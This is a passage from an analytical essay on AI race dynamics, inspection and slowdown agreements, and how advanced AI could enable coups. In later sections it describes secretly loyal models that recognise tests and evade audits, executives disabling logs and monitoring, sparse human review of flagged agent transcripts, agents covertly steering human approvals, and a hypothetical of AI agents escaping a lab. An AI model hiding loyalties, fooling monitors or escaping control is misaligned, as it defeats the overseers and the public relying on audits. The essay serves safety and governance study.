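- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed.
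- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and that AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster, whoever caused it | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. With two teams, if *P* is a team's chance of winning and *r* is its rival's safety level, the team's expected payoff is

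*P* × *s* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *e*) × *r*.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. This equilibrium depends heavily on what the teams know about capability. If two teams are bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the second half of the formula is zero, so each team cares only about winning safely.

Neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. A team that lowered its safety level to 0.9 would win about 55% of the time, but its AI would be safe only 90% of the time, so its chance of winning safely would fall to about 49%. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and there is no disaster.

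When each team knows only its own capability, a team with a capability of 1 knows that it is weaker than half of its possible rivals, so it takes more risk to catch up. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is half its capability. Stronger teams are therefore more careful, and the average chance of disaster is 33%.

Suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team gains nothing from its rival's success, so it is willing to drop every precaution, which gives it a score of 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. It would be 25% if each team knew only its own capability. But if the capabilities were 1.5 and 0.2, the stronger team could take full precautions and still win, and the risk would be zero.

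When developers know about their rivals, a close race becomes much more dangerous and a lopsided one becomes safer. With these numbers, the gap is small enough to force the leader to cut corners in three-quarters of races, and the average chance of disaster rises to 42%. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the risk in other cases.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | No knowledge | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
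|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Halving the enmity nearly halves the risk in the first case, while going from two teams to five raises it sharply. The last row is an exception to the claim in the summary of *Racing to the Precipice* that more information increases the danger. When capability matters little and the rivals are not too hostile, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion.

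Under the model, publishing methods also appears riskier than publishing test results, because methods help the weaker team close the gap, while test results only show rivals how large it is. When two bitter rivals know that they are equal, neither can take any precautions without falling behind.

### When information helps

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this assumption. They modelled two states whose research may succeed or fail partly by luck. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

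1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, the stronger state wins 65% of the time if *m* is 2 and 99.8% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger state always wins, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

A state that gives up its whole lead of 0.3 for safety lowers its chance of winning from 65% to 50% when luck matters a good deal, but from near certainty to 50% when leads are highly decisive. When luck matters more, two states that discover they are close therefore have less reason to abandon safety, and two that discover they are far apart still feel less pressure to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publicly known capabilities are safer than privately known ones except when leads are highly decisive.

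They give the atomic bomb as an example of a race driven by ignorance. American leaders did not know how far Germany's bomb program had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

It isn't obvious which case AI is closer to. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be decisive when a new technology extends an existing one, and developers have made much of their progress by scaling up known methods. This suggests that AI is closer to the dangerous case. But both models assume one race with one prize, and so far several companies have sold competing AI systems and earned billions from them. A developer that comes second this year can try again next year. This would change if AI began improving itself so quickly that whoever was ahead stayed ahead for good.

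A wide gap isn't always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also models competing states, and in its model a state that has fallen behind a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of this line of research, a larger gap makes disaster more likely when the rivals are bitter enemies. Bostrom's advice to keep the leader well ahead therefore works best when those behind can accept losing.

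### Inspection and agreements to slow down

The two race models leave out the most hopeful use of transparency, which is to let rivals reach agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to be more careful than they would be in equilibrium, and that secrecy would make such agreements harder to reach.

If the teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 both kept a promise to take full precautions, the stronger one would still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to zero. But the weaker team could win by secretly lowering its safety level to just under 0.7, which would make its AI almost 70% likely to be safe. The stronger team knows this, so it won't keep the promise unless it can check that its rival is keeping it too.

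The weaker side also needs a reason to agree to leave the race, since it gains nothing by simply conceding. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a pact in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the stronger side shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them to make sure they aren't building weapons. Sharing knowledge can speed up a race, but in this pact the leader shares it in exchange for the weaker side leaving the race.

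Arms control shows that bitter rivals can check on each other. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 of them while the other side's inspectors watched. Each country also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile. The inspectors didn't need to know how the missiles worked. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

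Inspectors can also miss work that has not been declared to them. The IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them. An AI developer could similarly open one research project to inspectors and secretly run another elsewhere.

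Inspectors would find a large AI project more easily than a biological weapons laboratory, because training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity. They would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing, because training a forbidden model and serving customers look much alike from outside the building. They would also have to work faster, since three months could be an AI developer's whole lead, while a country gains little by hiding a few missiles for that long. AI inspectors would probably have to stay on site, as the missile inspectors did.

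Amodei has similarly proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. Evaluators invited by a company can still reassure its competitors, but the company can ask them to leave.

### A limit that every developer would accept

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that careful developers will fall behind without shared rules, and they say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They don't say where the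 first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The week before, Pachocki had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining but before any later training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

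Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, called on Anthropic to publish its own scores. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did so on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as "responding in kind". Anthropic published its curve 12 days after OpenAI, without any law requiring it, which is a good example of competitors making each other more open.

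Kaplan praised loss as a research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. His first objection was that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese account of the article, lists some of the figures behind this objection, with scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
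|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Under a limit on loss, GPT-4o and o3 would have counted as almost the same model, and GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140. The index is Anthropic's own, but Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's graph also shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

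Second, Kaplan objected that a developer could change its score by adjusting its training or the test's format. Third, he argued that a limit on pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He wants several measures instead, including a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

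These objections are strong, but they don't make a limit on loss useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. Ivanov doubts we can assume that closed models behave the same way, but if they do, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by at most about half, which would be a large effect for such a simple rule.

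Cheating would be harder to deal with. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. To make losses comparable, an independent body could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it, measuring loss per character because companies divide text into fragments differently. Inspectors would still have to make sure each company had handed over its best model.

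A limit could also make the next stage of the race closer. While the leader waits at the limit, the others catch up, so several evenly matched developers may be ready to advance when the limit rises. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers are least cautious in this situation. The agreement would therefore have to control how quickly developers advance after the limit rises, as well as when they stop.

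### How much one company can do alone

Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if dangerous AI is six generations away once AI begins to improve itself, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days, and the delay would be shorter in practice if researchers did other useful work in the meantime. Amodei calls the commitment an experiment and a first small step. Its main value may be that embedded evaluators could check whether the company keeps such a promise, which would help if competitors were considering a longer wait.

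If a few companies agree on how capable AI may become, they gain some of the power that competition was supposed to deny them. Competition law also often forbids rivals to limit their output by agreement. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that rules set by elected governments would reduce this concentration of power, since the leading laboratories now largely write their own rules. Developers could still compete on price, reliability and service under a common limit on capability, so customers would keep much of their choice.

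### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Dario Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he would keep restricting exports to it and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, since the American lead might be enough if the work takes a few months.

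In September 2026 the United States took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow opened their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about nuclear accidents that might start a war. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation over the hotline could prevent retaliation.

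But a hotline carries only what companies have noticed and reported to their government, and what that government then chooses to share. It also gives neither country a way to check how capable the other's models are or whether a promised slowdown is happening. The Cold War hotline worked without inspectors because it was meant to prevent misunderstandings, whereas the missile treaty needed them because either side might secretly keep weapons it had agreed to give up.

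## What openness can do against a seizure of power from within

Agreements between companies or governments can protect them from each other, but not from their own leaders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Its main concern is heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. These people also have the most control over what outsiders learn, which makes a seizure of power from within the hardest case for openness.

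### Why a coup needs helpers

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how military plotters overcome this problem. He draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody objects, each soldier concludes that resistance would be dangerous. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest oppose it, because the opponents can't find out how many of them there are. This is a good reason to publicise opinions as well as acts, as Bentham wanted.

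Davidson thinks mature democracies have resisted military coups well. They have done less well against elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time, as in Venezuela. Such leaders still need many people to cooperate, and some of those people will balk at spying on the opposition or firing on a crowd. If AI could do their work, a leader would no longer have to persuade them.

### AI workers loyal to one leader

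Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup easier: AI workers that obey a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Exposing each one would require a different kind of disclosure.

AI can become too loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a company trains AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. If a leader later tells the AI to build a secret loyalty into its successor, it complies because the instruction, though unethical, is legal. In another example, a military trains robot soldiers to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when they conflict.

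Outsiders who could read the rules in advance might notice both gaps. Some developers already publish such rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that tells its Claude models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

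But Anthropic wrote its constitution for the models it offers for general access, and a leader planning a coup would probably use a different model. Readers of OpenAI's rules would also need to know who can change the boundaries and whether they apply to every model the company uses in-house. Forethought wants developers to show the full rules for sensitive uses, such as AI research and military work, to several independent parties, and to publish a redacted version. Developers should also publish how well their models follow the rules, because the rules describe only what the developer asked for.

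Even then, some orders would be hard to judge. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each claim the law is on their side, and no published rule can settle every such dispute. Staff, legislators and judges could at least argue about the most likely cases before the AI has to choose.

### Secret loyalties

Published rules would not reveal a secret loyalty, because the AI would appear to follow them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity* that current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for someone across many circumstances, but might gain both soon. But researchers have already trained small models to favour a particular person or organisation under narrow conditions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Auditors who could only question these models could not tell them from normal ones, even when they knew roughly what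 kind of loyalty to look for.

An auditor therefore needs to see how the developer made the model. Forethought would give auditors the training data, the code, the history of changes to both, and access to the model's internal workings. A developer could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store copies in several places. The fingerprint would no longer match if someone later altered the weights, but it would not reveal a loyalty added during training.

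The public can't use most of this material, and publishing it would help rivals and perhaps attackers. Citizens would have to rely on the auditors, so it matters who chooses and pays them.

### Exclusive access to the strongest models

A leader could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects access to the most capable models to narrow. Fewer companies will be able to afford them, and leaders inside each company may limit staff access for security reasons while demanding unrestricted and unmonitored use for themselves. These leaders could then ask the AI how to win elections, weaken the courts or hack the armed forces, and their opponents would have only weaker AI to help them respond.

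Outsiders can respond only if they know that such a model exists. Forethought wants developers to report what their internal models can do, who uses them, for what, and with how much computing power. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies currently disclose this information voluntarily, sporadically and using their own measures. System cards cover models at release, and California keeps confidential the summaries of internal-use risks that it receives under SB 53.

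Records of computing power are useful because even a secret project needs chips. Suppose a leader secretly uses 20,000 of a company's million chips. An inspector who adds up the chips assigned to each approved project would find 2% missing, much as Olken's engineers could compare a finished road with the bill for it. But if the leader assigned the chips to a real project with a vague name, such as security research, the totals would match, so the inspector would also need to see what the chips were running.

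Companies may resist such checks. Pistillo and colleagues report that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence in METR's assessment at Anthropic, the most extensive independent assessment so far. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through.

Forethought says this information should go to officials, legislators from all major parties, independent experts, and many of the company's employees. Telling only the president would make matters worse if the president were planning to abuse the AI.

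Some of these people should also be able to use the AI. Forethought would share the AI's strategic abilities widely, so that an opposition party could get advice as good as the government's. It would give hacking abilities first to those who protect critical systems, as in Project Glasswing, and AI research abilities to employees and auditors. Few people should have access to military abilities, which several government bodies would oversee. Each additional user increases the risk of misuse or theft, but going from one user to a handful of independent ones adds little risk and removes the greatest danger of a coup.

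### How a chief executive could build a loyal successor

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario that draws on Forethought's work. In it, the head of a leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside. AI already does most of the company's research, so he doesn't need an engineer's help.

| What he does | What could stop him | Why it fails in the story |
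|---|---|---|
| Asks an internal AI whether it could make the next model loyal to him | A log he can't switch off, or an AI that refuses | He has a model without safeguards that keeps no log |
| Obtains extra access and has staff turn off some monitoring | An employee who refuses or reports him | He says he is secretly investigating spies, and a few submissive employees comply |
| Has copies of the AI retrain the next model to serve him | An auditor who compares the approved training data with the data used | He has already disabled the oversight |
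| Lets the new model pass its loyalty to its successor | Auditors, or a rival with equally capable AI | The successor recognises tests, and the rivals' AI is weaker |
| Has the company lobby the government to give it its rivals' computing power | Officials who insist on several suppliers | Officials fear China and put the rivals' suspicions down to envy |

A government committee takes charge of the company only after the third step. The committee then relies on advice from an AI that secretly serves the chief executive, so further reports to the committee don't help.

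Stopping him early is much easier. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that at some point a person has to tell the AI what he wants in more or less ordinary language. Investigators could therefore concentrate on what people write to the AI instead of trying to understand everything it does. They could also test a model for loyalty to particular people. The essay counts about 25 likely beneficiaries, such as senior officials and company heads, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training.

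The weak point is that the chief executive may control the logs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging, and a company could go further by sending a copy of its leaders' requests directly to an outside body. That body could keep the copy sealed until an auditor or court had a reason to open it, which would protect most business secrets.

Requiring a second person's approval would help prevent an executive from changing a model's training alone. Forethought wants different human teams to control different stages of development for this reason. Developers could also avoid making models without safeguards. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the Alignment Forum summary of Forethought's report, thought companies could plausibly train models that were very useful internally but still refused harmful requests.

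Less secretively, the chief executive might edit the company's internal rules so that the AI sides with him in any conflict, and publish only a summary that omits the change. An auditor with the full text could find it in an afternoon.

Punishment is a poor deterrent in all these cases. A leader who takes over the state can cancel his own punishment, and the gain is so large that even a small chance of success might tempt someone to try. The logs and audits therefore have to expose the plot early enough for people to stop it, because exposing it afterwards may achieve nothing.

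### Fewer people to notice

The chief executive's second step works because a few employees obey him. As AI takes over more of the work, that step may not involve any employees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Pistillo and colleagues collect figures showing that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and that AI led 26% of the company's AI research work, up from less than 1% in February. AI led a task if it did most of the work after a general request while people supervised.

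People see very little of what these agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. If a plot produced 100 of the flagged transcripts and staff chose at random, the chance that they read even one would be about 5%. In practice, software filters the flagged transcripts first, which should improve the odds if it picks out the most suspicious ones, but the odds would be close to zero if the plotter had altered the filter.

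Unlike a human engineer, an AI worker that sees something wrong might not resign, call a journalist or mention it to a friend unless someone had designed it to. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when anyone asks for help with a coup. This could replace some of the human witnesses lost when AI does the work, but false alarms could expose innocent people, and a leader who can retrain the AI can remove the feature. Better whistleblower laws don't solve the problem either, because they can protect only people who know about the wrongdoing.

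Keeping people formally in charge may not be enough. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants, 86% of the time, chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. They suggest planting flawed proposals to see whether the people who approve major decisions notice, much as airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. They also want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as whether to start a large training run or weaken the monitoring of agents.

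There is still some time to do this. METR examined AI research inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Someone plotting to seize power in 2026 would therefore probably still have needed skilled people, any of whom could have revealed the plot.

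Outsiders also need to check companies' claims about how far automation has gone. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR saw unredacted drafts for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it could also judge what the public version left out.

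### Why published weights may not reveal a loyalty

Releasing the weights would let thousands of researchers search for a secret loyalty, and they could keep trying as their methods improved. But nobody can identify a loyalty just by reading the weights. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train open-weight models to have simple loyalties that audits miss when they examine only the models' answers.

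Rare behaviour is especially hard to find. If a model showed a loyalty in one conversation in a million, a tester running 10,000 random conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. Testers can improve their odds by writing situations in which a particular leader would benefit, but a capable model might detect the test. Researchers with the weights can also examine the model's internals, though they may struggle to distinguish a special loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about that person.

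The weights also don't show who gave which instructions during training. A leader would be unlikely to publish the internal model that helped him build the loyalty, so the public might see only the finished product.

Crude favouritism is easier to catch. In July 2025 outsiders noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. The outsiders had access only to the product, not to the model's weights.

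### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a middle way in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds it to keep it secret for months while using it to develop more powerful AI. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced new abilities three to nine months after achieving them.

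A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably misjudge its safety and lose control of it. If they kept control, they would have unprecedented power. He expects the company to tell the president early, because a president who has approved the secrecy will see a whistleblower as a traitor.

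Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he feared it would intensify the race. He now thinks developers will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out what they are doing whether or not the American public does. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

That comparison is a stronger argument for telling Congress than for telling everyone. Developers also don't always move as fast as they can. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training in 2026, and news of a competitor's breakthrough might have cut those delays short. Kokotajlo may therefore underestimate the harm publicity does, though it does much less harm if developers share test results and keep their methods secret.

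His compromise does roughly that. The public would know what the latest AI can do, and scientists could study it and criticise the developer's safety case, the argument that the AI is safe. Terrorists would not get the weights. Once a company's AI reached a certain level, the company would publish its best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using in-house. Employees could publicly criticise the safety case without prior approval.

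This would make a powerful model much harder to hide, and would probably catch more honest mistakes. It would do less to expose a chief executive's private use of the model. The researchers would see only their own conversations, so auditors would still need the logs.

A deeper objection, made in the first reply to the essay, is that whoever chooses the AI's goals has the power. Informing the president may therefore only transfer that power from the company to the White House, and informing the public doesn't give the public a vote. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from many more people. Disclosure therefore helps most when it reaches someone who can block a decision, such as a legislature that controls the project's budget.

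### One project or several

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI efforts into one national project. Forethought accepts that this could reduce racing, pay for more safety work and better protect model weights from foreign spies. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams also generally meant less danger.

If there were only one AI project, its head would be in an excellent position to stage a coup. The project would have no competitors with the knowledge to check its models, and none pushing it to share its best ones. The whole government and military would depend on one supplier, so a single secret loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

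Several suppliers can check each other's work, since the same plotter is unlikely to have corrupted them all. Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of producing disloyal AI.

| | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is disloyal | 10% | 27% |
| Chance that most are disloyal | 10% | 2.8% |
| Chance that all are disloyal | 10% | 0.1% |

With three suppliers, a plotter is far less likely to control most of the AI but more likely to control some of it. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed even if only 10% of military AI were secretly loyal to the plotter, provided the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A government with several suppliers would therefore also need to decide in advance how the remaining systems should respond in such a crisis, and who could order them to.

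Forethought recommends avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government creates one anyway, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations to oversee it, and wants several organisations to sell access to its models. The same safeguards would be useful if one company won the race. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one company is more likely than not to win, because AI may speed up its own development.

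### Whether leaders would remove the safeguards

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. A chief executive can dismiss an internal safety team, end an auditor's contract or order staff to turn off logging.

It gives several reasons why the safeguards would still help. A government can't on its own change a supplier's terms of service, and people who benefit from shared information or authority will resist losing it. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years removing obstacles. And since nobody knows yet who will be in a position to stage a coup, even powerful people have reason to support protection against one.

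The last argument is least persuasive to those who are already ahead, because they can guess who will be in a position to seize power. The argument about opportunists is stronger, and it favours safeguards that someone else controls. A chief executive can't delete a court's copy of the logs or take back what legislators have already learned about a model. Regular reports also help, because a leader who stops them alerts everyone expecting the next one. But if the head of state is the plotter, courts and legislators may themselves be under attack, and copies held abroad might be safer.

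The danger may also be less likely than these scenarios suggest. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator with AI's help at 2% to 20%, assuming AI doesn't take over. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives a 10% chance of any AI-enabled coup over 30 years. These are guesses about events with no precedent, and the people making them chose to work on the problem.

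The chief executive's scenario depends on several conditions, including his company being well ahead of its competitors. In late 2026, however, several developers had released models of similar ability. One LessWrong reader doubted that slightly biased AI advice could make a very small chance of dictatorship more than ten times larger, but found the scenario more plausible after others pointed out that the AI in it was vastly better than people at politics.

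The story also assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the tension between these assumptions. The plotter can't check the AI's goals any better than his auditors can, so he would have to risk everything without knowing whether it was serving him or only using him until it could act alone.
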